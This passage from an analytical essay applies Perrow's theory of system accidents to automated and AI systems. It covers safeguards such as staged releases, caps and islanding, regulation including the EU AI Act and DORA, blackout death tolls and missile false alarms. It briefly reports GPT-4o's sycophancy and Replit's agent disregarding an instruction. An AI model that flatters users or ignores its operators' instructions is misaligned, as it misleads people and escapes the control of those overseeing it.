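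Perrow refused such a convenient example, which shows that his theory can exclude cases. He also gave a usable test, which is whether the people in charge knew or should have known about the danger.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies this test alongside Perrow's two kinds of accident. "Neglect" means that people had a clear warning or skipped a standard precaution. Perrow did not treat neglect as a separate category, but it matches his reasons for excluding Bhopal and the 2008 crisis. Most of these failures did not involve AI.

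| Case | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | Neglect | FirstEnergy had left trees untrimmed under its lines, and a silent software fault hid the results |
| Flash crash, 2010 | System accident | Programs that followed their instructions reacted to one another |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Neglect | The firm lacked working limits and a second check, and nobody acted on the emails |
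| Treasuries, 2014 | Unresolved | Investigators found no single cause |
| Sterling, 2016 | Unresolved | Several causes are likely, but nobody has established how the fall began |
| Southwest, 2022 | Neglect | A similar breakdown had occurred 14 months earlier |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | Component failure | One program could not handle an unusual plan, and its backup was identical |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Component failure | One bad file crashed every computer in the same way |
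| Virginia data centres, 2024 | System accident with little harm | Each site protected itself, and planning studies had not predicted the joint effect |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | System accident | No single cause was enough, and a remedy for one problem worsened another |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | System accident, provisionally | Changes that looked good separately did harm together |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025 | Component failure | Three separate software faults happened to overlap |
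| Cloudflare, 2025 | Component failure | An oversized file crashed the programs that read it |

Knight's failure is a close case. It looks like a system accident, because the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone. The book *Meltdown*, by Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik, includes Knight among the disasters it explains with Perrow's ideas, according to LeadershipNow (2018). But the SEC thought that a routine check could have prevented the failure, and the firm had already had an expensive warning. Clearfield and Tilcsik also consider the disasters in their book preventable, according to Kinni's (2018) review.

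If stalled warnings are enough to make an accident a case of neglect, then Three Mile Island, Perrow's founding case, may be one too, because a warning memo stalled at Babcock and Wilcox.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Perrow's entry describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release in 1985. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Almost any investigation will find an ignored memo or an unread email, and nobody counts the similar memos at firms where nothing went wrong. Knight's lack of a working limit is better evidence of neglect than the emails, because anyone could have checked for it before the failure.

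In the unresolved cases, the opposite risk is calling a failure a system accident because nobody has explained it, when investigators may simply have lacked the records.

The 2010 crash is easier to classify under Leveson's approach than under Perrow's. Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of failures, but few programs failed in any ordinary sense on 6 May 2010. The herding by AI agents that worries Breeden would be the same sort of accident as the crash.

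### What is left without "inevitable"

Better control might have prevented most of the failures in the table, including system accidents such as the Iberian blackout. Perrow's claim that safeguards in such systems must eventually fail therefore goes beyond the evidence, and people who run AI in finance or logistics have no reason to treat failure as inevitable.

Coupling is still informative because the type of accident is a poor guide to how long people will have to respond. Knight and Southwest both ignored earlier trouble, but Knight passed its own limit in about a second, while Southwest's difficulties built up over days. UK air traffic control and CrowdStrike both suffered component failures. Controllers had several hours of stored flight data, but a computer that received CrowdStrike's file crashed before anyone could intervene. In each pair, the time available depended on the slack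 around the fault.

High-reliability practices can help people use that time better. Staff who treat silence as suspicious might have discovered FirstEnergy's failed alarms within ten minutes instead of ninety, which would have left over an hour and a half to shed load. In Spain on 28 April 2025, even vigilant operators would have had at most 57 seconds from 12:32 p.m. until the first large disconnection.

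## How could loose coupling be kept, and what works against it?

Slack can help people notice a fault while it is small, act without a diagnosis, or keep a service going during the repair, but organisations have to set up most forms of it before anything goes wrong. Spain's grid lacked reserves in 2025, for example, and somebody would have had to pay for them months earlier, when they looked unnecessary.

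### Releasing changes in stages

A company can release a change in stages, giving it first to a small share of its machines or customers and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. People may not notice a fault any sooner, but it does less harm in the meantime. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of them and staff had noticed just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed. At 15 minutes each, repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

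A company has to both install a change and switch it on in stages. Knight Capital staged only the installation, so flagged orders reached all its servers at once.

The first stage of a gradual release can miss rare faults. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and a new version gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. A first stage with 1 percent of the traffic would produce about one such answer a day, with a 37 percent chance of none on a given day, and someone would still have to recognise any that appeared. A small trial also can't reveal harm that appears only when many people use the same system. A trading model might behave well while one firm in a hundred uses it but set off a rush to sell when half of them do.

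The other cost is delay, which is why CrowdStrike skipped the stages for its small updates.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback needs an old version that still works. Storing that version is easy, but keeping everything around it compatible takes more work. If new software saves its records in a new format, the old software may not be able to read them. Careful engineers therefore make such a change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and only the second writes the new one, so staff can go back one release at any point.

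A firm that rents a model from an AI company has less control, because the supplier decides how long old versions remain available. A bank that wanted to return to last year's model might find that the supplier had retired it. The bank could negotiate a longer period, or keep a simpler system of its own as a backup.

### Limits outside the AI

Staged release and rollback cannot bring back money or goods that have already left. To limit such losses, an organisation can put a separate program between the AI and the outside world that counts the AI's actions and blocks any beyond a set rate or amount, much as brokers' software must under Rule 15c3-5. The limit has to be outside the AI component so that it still works if the AI disregards an instruction, as Replit's agent did, or if engineers accidentally disable an internal check, as Knight's did.

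Suppose a retailer's AI system normally sends suppliers £10,000 of orders an hour, day and night. Just after midnight, a faulty update raises this to £200,000 an hour. Staff notice after six hours, when a supplier phones to ask whether the orders are real. The numbers are invented.

The retailer could have capped each day's orders at £300,000, a quarter above normal. It could also have held every order for two hours before sending it, so that staff had time to cancel it.

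| Safeguards | Orders sent before staff stop the system |
|---|---|
| None | £1.2 million |
| Two-hour delay | £800,000 |
| Daily cap | £300,000 |
| Delay and cap | £300,000 |
| Delay and cap, with an alert when the system reaches the cap and a response within an hour | £100,000 |

The delay helps only if staff learn of the fault before the held orders leave. On its own, it saves the last two hours of orders. The cap alone saves much more, because the system reaches it after an hour and a half. Adding the delay to the cap saves nothing more, because the last permitted order leaves after three and a half hours and nobody checks until hour six. If the cap also alerts staff and they take an hour to stop the system, only the first half hour's orders will have gone. If they respond within half an hour, they can cancel everything.

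If the cap resets at midnight and the fault begins at 10 p.m., the system can use the rest of one day's allowance and all of the next day's, and send £380,000 of orders before staff notice. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this. A fault that makes the system order too little, as in the insulin example, would never reach the cap, so the retailer also needs a minimum.

A modest fault could pass both tests. If the system ordered 20 percent too much, it would send orders worth £288,000 a day and stay under the cap. After 30 days the unwanted stock would come to £1.44 million, more than the £1.14 million the dramatic fault would produce in six hours without safeguards. The retailer would have much longer to notice, though, and could order less the next month.

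The safeguards also cause problems when nothing has gone wrong. In a busy week before Christmas, the shop might need £450,000 of goods a day, and the cap would block a third of that. Managers would raise the cap and might forget to lower it again, a mistake FINRA found at some brokers. With a two-hour delay, an order placed at 4 p.m. would miss a supplier's 5 p.m. deadline for next-day delivery, so the shop would have to order earlier or keep a little more stock.

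### Confirming what nobody can undo

A person can also confirm an action before it becomes irreversible. This protects against faults that no numerical limit would catch, such as an order of the right size sent to the wrong address. If the retailer's system placed 500 orders a day and each took two minutes to check, staff would spend almost 17 hours checking them and would soon approve them by habit. If they checked only the 25 orders a day that were unusually large or that suppliers would not take back, they would need 50 minutes and could read each one properly.

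Organisations therefore have to sort actions by whether someone can undo them, and they can sometimes change which ones are reversible. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. During that time, the bank can still stop a payment that would otherwise have been final. The delay also means that some honest customers' payments arrive late.

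### Auctions instead of a race

In share trading, a firm that waits even a thousandth of a second loses business to one that doesn't. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposes a rule that would slow every firm at once.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, a dealer who has offered to sell at the old price tries to withdraw the offer while other firms' programs try to accept it. If the dealer and nine rivals are equally fast, the dealer withdraws the offer in time only one time in ten. Dealers make up for these losses by charging all their customers a little more, and every firm has a reason to spend money on speed.

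Budish and his co-authors measured one such race, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. When their prices drifted apart, the median opportunity to profit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms had become much faster, but the profit per contract for being first hardly changed.

In their alternative, a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. Arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. If one firm is faster than another by δ (delta) and the interval lasts τ (tau), the faster firm can profit from news that the slower one misses only when the news arrives in a window of length δ near the end of the interval. This happens in a share

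δ/τ

of cases. For a firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster and an interval of 100 milliseconds, the share is one in a thousand. Most of the time, firms have to compete by offering a better price.

Auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast for a person to step in between them. Sterling's 38-second fall in 2016 would have spanned 380 such auctions. Programs would have longer to work with the same information, and regulators could more easily reconstruct events, since everyone would see the market change at the same moments. But the proposal's main benefit is that it would remove the reward for cutting slack, which a single firm cannot do by slowing down on its own.

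The argument for auctions is based on a model and on measurements of the race between traders to be fastest. Investors would no longer be able to trade at any instant, and an exchange might lose customers to its rivals if it were the only one to adopt auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, which most other exchanges use.

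### Cells and islands

Dividing a service into isolated cells limits how far a fault can spread. Each cell is a complete copy of the service with its own servers and data, and serves only some of the customers. If there are 20 equal cells and one customer's data crashes a cell, the other 95 percent of customers are unaffected.

If NERL had divided its flight plans between two cells, one might have kept running after a single plan stopped the other. Staff would then have had only half the plans to enter by hand, though that was still far more than they could manage. The cells would also have had to share data, because controllers need to see all the aircraft in their airspace, whichever cell processed the plans. A fault in one cell could then spread to the other through the shared data.

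Cells don't protect against a fault that every copy contains, unless the company updates them one at a time. They are also not fully separate if they all send requests to the same outside AI model. And they need more spare capacity, because a busy cell can't use a quiet one's servers.

Grid operators use the same idea when they split a failing grid into islands. Left alone, relays cut lines wherever overloads occur, and the resulting pieces may have far too much or too little generation. In controlled islanding, engineers choose the boundaries instead. They group generators swinging in step and look for lines whose loss would least disturb the balance on each side.

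Suppose one region generates 3,000 MW and uses 3,600, and its neighbour generates 5,000 MW and uses 4,400. The line between them carries 600 MW. If operators open the line, the first region must immediately cut off 600 MW of demand, a sixth of its total, and the second must reduce its generation by the same amount. Both regions can then keep running. If the line had been carrying 2,000 MW, the first region might have collapsed before automatic load shedding could restore the balance.

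Europe's grid has survived several unplanned splits. On 4 November 2006 it broke into three parts after a German operator switched off a line to let a ship pass beneath it. Western Europe was short of power, and automatic relays cut off about 15 million households, but operators reconnected the three parts in 38 minutes. When the grid broke in two in January 2021, operators rejoined it in about an hour, and few customers lost power. The grid was in fairly good condition before both of those splits. When Spain and Portugal were cut off from the rest of the grid on 28 April 2025, they were already losing generation, and their grid collapsed. Islanding, which means separating part of a grid so that it runs on its own, works best early, before anyone can be sure that it is necessary. Operators face the same difficult choice with load shedding.

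### Stock, spare capacity and practice

An old way to add slack is to keep more on hand than the work requires. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off its parts supply, Toyota made its suppliers keep two to six months' worth of computer chips (Reuters, *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, 2021). When chips became scarce worldwide in early 2021, Toyota kept its factories running while competitors reduced output. But the shortage outlasted the stock, and that August Toyota announced that it would cut its worldwide production for September by 40 percent. Several months would be ample time to repair a faulty ordering system, but the chip industry took years to overcome the shortage.

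Stock protects against almost any cause of a delay, so its owner doesn't have to guess what will fail. It is much less useful for goods that spoil and for services, which can't be stored. Hospitals and control rooms rely instead on spare staff and equipment, and on people who have practised. But spare staff who only wait for a failure lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned.

In December 2025 the non-profit The Future Society brought together 36 experts from government, industry and research to discuss AI incidents. Its report on the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, says that many organisations have response plans but have never tested them, and that some staff were trained so long ago that they no longer remember the training. Some participants called for automatic circuit breakers and for regular drills like those in aviation and nuclear power. These proposals had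 notable support but not consensus, and the report does not give the number of organisations that have tested their plans.

### When safeguards cause trouble

Each of these measures adds something to a system that may already be too complicated to follow. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan's paper on guarding nuclear sites, describes three ways backups can make a system less safe. A backup may share a hidden fault with the original, as NERL's second processor did. People may do their jobs less carefully because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. And an organisation that feels better protected may take more risk.

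The second effect can be large. If one inspector misses 5 percent of faults, two who work independently miss a quarter of 1 percent. If each begins to rely on the other and misses 25 percent, the pair misses 6.25 percent, more than one careful inspector would miss alone. Because of the cap, the retailer's staff might look less closely at the AI system's orders, and managers might let the system order from more suppliers.

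Safeguards can also act when nothing is wrong. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012), a review for the British government, compared financial markets with nuclear power. A reactor's protection system can override everything else and force a shutdown, but a needless shutdown costs money and can create a hazard. Engineers therefore need two targets, one for how often the system may fail to act and one for how often it may act by mistake, such as once in ten years. Markets had no comparable way to state how much to trust their controls.

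The second target is hard to meet. Suppose a monitor checks a trading program once a minute, or about 97,500 times in a year of trading days, and wrongly stops it once in 10,000 checks. That is almost ten needless stops a year. If real faults occur once every two years, staff will see about 20 false stops for each real one and will be tempted to loosen the monitor or switch it off.

Bloomfield and Wetherilt also noticed that limits on reactors had become more complicated as engineers understood the plants better. A simple limit has to be cautious because it covers many conditions. A computer that calculates the limit for present conditions lets the plant run closer to the point where it becomes unsafe and earn more, but people then have to trust the computer and its data. AI could adjust caps and stock levels in the same way. A cap that rises before Christmas is more convenient than a fixed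 one, but a fault in the sales forecast could raise it at the wrong moment.

Adding many safeguards is not always better than limiting the process itself. Bloomfield and Wetherilt described two extremes for trading. Rules could constrain it so tightly that it needed no further protection, or leave it free and rely on very fast and trustworthy protection, like an unstable aircraft that can fly only because computers continuously correct it. They expected most markets to need something in between. A simple fixed cap is near the first extreme, and although it is crude, staff can understand it even in the middle of the night.

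### Who pays for slack, and who benefits

Slack costs money every day, and its benefits are rare and often go to other people. Suppose a distributor keeps £10 million of extra stock, which costs £2 million a year in storage and interest. Once in 20 years, on average, the stock prevents a failure that would cost the distributor £15 million and its customers £60 million. The distributor saves an average of £0.75 million a year, so it would do better without the stock. Including its customers, the average saving is £3.75 million a year, so the stock is worth having. These figures are invented, but the gap between private and total savings can be far wider in practice. FirstEnergy saved the cost of trimming some trees, which then touched its power lines and helped cause the 2003 blackout across parts of eight states and Ontario.

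A firm that removes its slack gains immediately, because it can cut its prices while a more careful competitor is still paying to prepare for an emergency that hasn't happened. A manager who stays in a job for five years has only about a 23 percent chance of seeing a once-in-20-years failure, so most managers who cut spare stock will look sensible for as long as they are there. Danielsson and Uthemann expected the same competitive pressure to push people out of trading decisions.

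Courts could make firms pay for the harm they do to others, but this works poorly for the kind of accident Perrow described. As The Future Society points out, a claimant usually has to prove that a particular company was negligent, which is very hard when the harm came from several companies' decisions and none of them was careless. Contracts often prevent the companies from seeing each other's data, so they may not know what caused the harm either. The European Commission proposed a law that would have made such claims easier to prove for AI, but withdrew it in early 2025.

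Firms can resist the pressure to cut their buffers. Toyota's rivals could see how much its chip stockpile helped it in 2021, and customers who depend on a supplier can demand proof of its fallback. But a hospital can judge how long its own insulin will last far more easily than how quickly a wholesaler's AI would recover from a failure. Rules that apply to every firm remove the advantage of cutting buffers first, much as batch auctions would remove the advantage of speed in trading. Governments have begun to write some of these rules.

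### The EU's AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people supervising such a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

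The rule sets no time limit for stopping a system, only a duty proportionate to the risk and context, so a stop button that takes an hour could comply as well as one that works within a second. Some systems also have no safe state to stop in.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but are not required to. The specific duty to control feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs, applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. But a model that does not learn after release can still form a feedback loop with other firms' models through market prices.

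Much depends on which systems count as high-risk. In infrastructure, the class covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and software that looks for anomalies on a grid to support decisions about shutdowns. These examples are based on draft guidelines. The Commission consulted on the guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

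A supervised system that forecasts imbalances on the grid falls outside the class because, according to the European Commission, it has no direct link to harm. The Commission accepts that the system's errors could mislead companies that trade electricity and affect the grid's stability. Requiring a direct link may be a reasonable way to keep the class small, but indirect links matter most in a system accident.

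The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading or ordering inventory. The retailer's system therefore wouldn't count as high-risk, and the insulin wholesaler's probably wouldn't either.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late, and that the new dates are fixed. It adds that a system already on the market by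 the relevant date will fall under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator could therefore install a system in 2027 and run it for years without a compliant stop function, as long as it makes no significant design changes.

### Resilience rules for finance

Financial firms in the EU already have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. These duties cover AI because they cover all the technology a firm depends on. Firms must set recovery times for their functions, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. All but the smallest must also keep spare computing capacity. Firms have to build their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to stop trouble from spreading, which is a kind of islanding.

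Britain's operational resilience rules require banks, insurers, payment companies and larger investment firms to identify their important services and decide how long each could be disrupted before the harm to customers became intolerable. This limit is called an impact tolerance. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios, and they must test whether they can.

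An impact tolerance is close to a propagation time, so these rules come nearest to the condition for timely correction. If a bank decides that customers can manage without payments for 24 hours, it has to show that it could notice a failure, decide what to do and restore the service within that time. But each firm sets its own limit, and the limit concerns disrupted services, so it is better suited to a payment system that stops than to a lending model that keeps running and gives wrong answers for a month.

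### Montana's shutdown rule

Montana came close to requiring manual fallback by law. In early 2025 its legislature considered a bill on critical infrastructure controlled by AI, such as power plants and water systems. The original version, reproduced in LegiPlex (2025), would have required operators to keep a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test the plan every year. Operators would also have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, while considering what disruption the shutdown might cause.

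In the amended text, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), legislators replaced all of this with a duty to write a risk management policy. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), a lobbying firm's newsletter. As enacted in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the duty begins only after the operator has started to use the system. The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised standard, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. One of the standards named in the law, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently a slip for 42001.

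The law applies only to AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) doesn't explain what makes a decision consequential, but it excludes narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, and software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns. An AI forecast that engineers use to plan the next day's generation could plausibly count as preparatory work.

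The rest of the act allows governments in Montana to restrict the private use of computers only for a compelling public interest, and the restriction must be narrow. The original bill included an example of such an interest: making sure that people could shut down an AI system and take back control of a facility. Legislators changed this example too, and it now mentions only a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a future shutdown rule might still survive in court, but it would be harder to defend than under the first draft.

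### What none of these rules requires

Apart from special rules for trading, such as the EU's five-second limit for alerts, none of these laws requires an organisation to measure how quickly its AI could do irreversible harm and to prove that people could stop it sooner. British banks do something similar for disrupted services, but a port or a wholesaler doesn't have to.

These provisions also don't require an organisation to keep people who can do the work without the AI. A firm could arguably satisfy DORA with a second automated system, even one built on the same model as the first. Only Montana's deleted clause called for operators to show every year that they could manage without AI.

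The laws also apply to each organisation separately. Each bank tests its own recovery, and each provider designs its own stop button. None of the laws requires anyone to assess what would happen if a hundred firms pressed their buttons in the same minute.

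## Could such a failure become a catastrophe with no goal-directed AI involved?

If a hundred firms stopped their AI systems in the same minute, many customers would probably lose money or go without deliveries for a while. Whether such a failure could become a catastrophe depends on how quickly the harm arrives, how large it grows, and whether people can recover afterwards. The market crashes and blackouts are fairly strong evidence that harm can arrive before people can correct it, though they involved conventional software. The pound crashed in 2016 and the Spanish grid collapsed in 2025, both too fast for anyone to step in, but the pound soon regained most of its loss, and Spain had power again by the next morning.

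The scale of a "catastrophe" also needs defining. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow worried about systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Some people who fear losing control of AI are worried about far greater harm, up to human extinction.

### The toll of two blackouts

The North American blackout of 2003 cost billions of dollars. Deaths from that blackout and the Iberian one of 2025 are harder to count. Officials confirmed eight in the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them involved makeshift lighting, heating or generators, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning or fires. Other people may die because an ambulance comes late or a breathing machine stops, without anyone recording the blackout as the cause.

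Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number beyond what they would expect over the same days without a blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, predicted the normal number of deaths from 15 years of records, allowing for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's routine mortality monitoring system. Anderson and Bell (2012) studied the 2003 blackout in New York City.

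| Place and period | Excess deaths | 95 percent range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | About 90 | – | Anderson and Bell |
| Spain, 2025, first three days | 167 | 28 to 300 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
| Spain, 2025, first three days | 147 | −35 to 330 | García-García and colleagues |
| Spain, 2025, whole week | 72 | −202 to 319 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
| Portugal, 2025, first three days | 6 | −65 to 73 | Konstantinoudis and Riou |

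Women aged 85 or over account for 98 of the 167 deaths in Spain. The excess fades when measured over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have, or because the extra days add random variation.

New York's toll was about three times higher per resident than Spain's. New York's blackout came on a hot day, and accidental deaths more than doubled, while the weather in Spain was mild. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

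By Perrow's measure, these blackouts come close to a catastrophe without clearly being one. They probably killed fewer people because they were short. If Spain's power had stayed off for 30 days instead of about ten hours, deaths at the same rate would have reached about 12,000. This estimate is crude because the rate might fall if the frailest people died early, but would rise as hospitals ran out of generator fuel. Still, it suggests that the death toll depends more on how long a service takes to restore than on how fast it collapses.

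### Why past cascades ended

A blackout stops spreading when there is nothing left to disconnect, or when relays have cut off the failing region. Knight's losses stopped growing once the firm stopped sending orders, and falling markets rebounded or closed. People could then start repairs, and nothing in the system was trying to undo them. The same flight plan stopped NERL's software after every restart, but always in the same way, so a single fix was enough.

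Perrow gave another reason for optimism when he wrote that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. A chemical release becomes a second Bhopal only if there is a large amount of poison, the wind carries it toward people who live nearby in flimsy homes and get no warning, and the plant's emergency response fails. In 1974 an explosion devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England and part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, so few people were at work and many residents were out shopping.

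A catastrophe requires all four of Perrow's conditions to hold at once, but this protects people much less if the conditions share a cause. Suppose each condition holds in one release in five, independently of the others. All four then coincide in one release in 625, and the 17 dangerous releases that the US government counted over 20 years would have about a 3 percent chance of producing a catastrophe. If the conditions instead share a cause, so that whenever one holds the other three also hold half the time, one release in ten causes a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one in 17 releases is 83 percent.

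Copies of the same software can fail together from a shared cause. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, but thousands of identical machines may. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers in much this way. Perrow's argument is therefore less reassuring where many organisations depend on one AI supplier.

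Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect few organisations to get into that position quickly. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk of child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also argue that countries have little reason to race each other into careless adoption, because the accidents would happen mostly at home. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not produce an arms race. But their evidence on slow adoption comes mainly from decisions about individuals, so it is a weaker guide to trading and stock control, where software acted without human approval before modern AI arrived.

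### When repairs need the services that failed

A power cut spreads harm by stopping other services that need electricity, such as phones, card payments, trains and water pumps. Grid engineers need some of these services to restore power, as the phone failures during Spain's restart showed.

Suppose engineers can restart a grid in ten hours if their phones work, but work at a quarter of that speed if the phones fail. With 12 hours of backup power for the phones, they finish in ten hours. With six, they have done 60 percent of the work when the phones fail. The remaining four hours' work then takes 16 hours, for a total of 22. If the engineers' generators run out of fuel on the second day because filling stations can't pump it or take payment, the work slows again. The figures are invented, but they show how a dependence that makes no difference to a short outage can more than double a longer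 one.

Such a loop becomes permanent only if progress falls to zero, and neither blackout came close. Spain restarted partly with its neighbours' power. A failure that reached every neighbour at once would leave fewer sources of power for a restart, though hydroelectric stations could still start without outside power.

There is little direct evidence on how failures spread from one service to another. *Blackout in Spain* describes the 2025 event as the first blackout that researchers had studied nationally with a focus on emergency medical services. Konstantinoudis and Riou could not test whether longer outages killed more people, because nobody had published detailed restoration times by region. AI could add another link between services, since a bank, a port and a hospital might all use models from the same company. But no recorded AI fault has disabled all three, and the overlapping chatbot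 outages of September 2026 may not have shared a cause.

### Missile warnings

A fast error could cause irreversible harm most directly in military warning systems, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile. The best-documented errors in these systems involved conventional electronics. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes one at Strategic Air Command. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display there showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

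The display drew on data from NORAD, the centre that analysed missile warnings. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, and when Strategic Air Command phoned, they reported no sign of a launch.

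Within minutes every command post had decided that the warning was false. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. Staff could decide quickly because they had independent sources to compare and did not need to find the faulty chip first. Three days later NORAD set off a second alert while trying to reproduce the fault.

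The response was harder to stop. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because preparing it was routine in that kind of emergency conference. According to a declassified timeline published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could have taken less.

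The two senators nevertheless concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147 about possible threats. Only four events reached the next level, and none reached the conference that would have included the president. This is strong evidence for the sceptical case, because the checks caught the error even though people had very little time and nuclear war was at stake.

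However, the checks depended on luck as well as good design. In the false alarm of November 1979, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had failed to confirm an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The same organisation argues in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down or radars had picked up unrelated launches. Such a coincidence was possible, since one of the senators' four events was a real Soviet launch of four submarine missiles during troop training in March 1980.

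Judgement mattered too. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Scharre admits nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

AI might reduce such errors by recognising sunlight on clouds. But if it combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, staff might lose the separate displays that let them spot the error in 1980.

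### Flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warns of a "flash war," in which automated forces could escalate a conflict as quickly as trading programs drove down prices in 2010. No authority could make two armies pause the way a regulator can make traders pause. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he describes how every government could end up commanding forces that act faster than it can decide, even if none wants to. Each country automates more to keep up with its rivals' speed, and the rivals respond by automating further.

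He measures a weapon's danger partly by the damage it could do before anyone corrected it. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has already located. The Harpy, a flying munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and destroys the first enemy radar it finds. With the same recognition fault, the Harpy would have more chances to hit the wrong thing, but it could hit only one. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, and every drone in a fleet could share the fault. By contrast, after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, crews could stop them from firing again.

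No war has started this way, so the argument relies heavily on a loose comparison with markets. Trading programs interact constantly on shared exchanges, while rival weapons seldom meet in peacetime. Ships and aircraft also take minutes or hours to reach each other, though cyberweapons do not. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, judges the real risk behind common fears about military AI to be low. It says these fears often overlook the other checks in the larger process by which armed forces use weapons. This fairly describes existing practice, but competition in speed could remove some of those checks, which is what worries Scharre. Neither side can point to data on how fast this is happening.

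Such a failure could also happen with weapons that need a human order to fire. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law extends the comparison with the flash crash to software that advises commanders. A commander who habitually accepts the software's advice adds little delay.

### Harm without a culprit

In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. One of their six types, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from automated processes that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating or deploying. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010. They write that people reversed the damage afterwards, but they warn that reversal may not always be possible. In 2010, most of the recovery came from ordinary buying.

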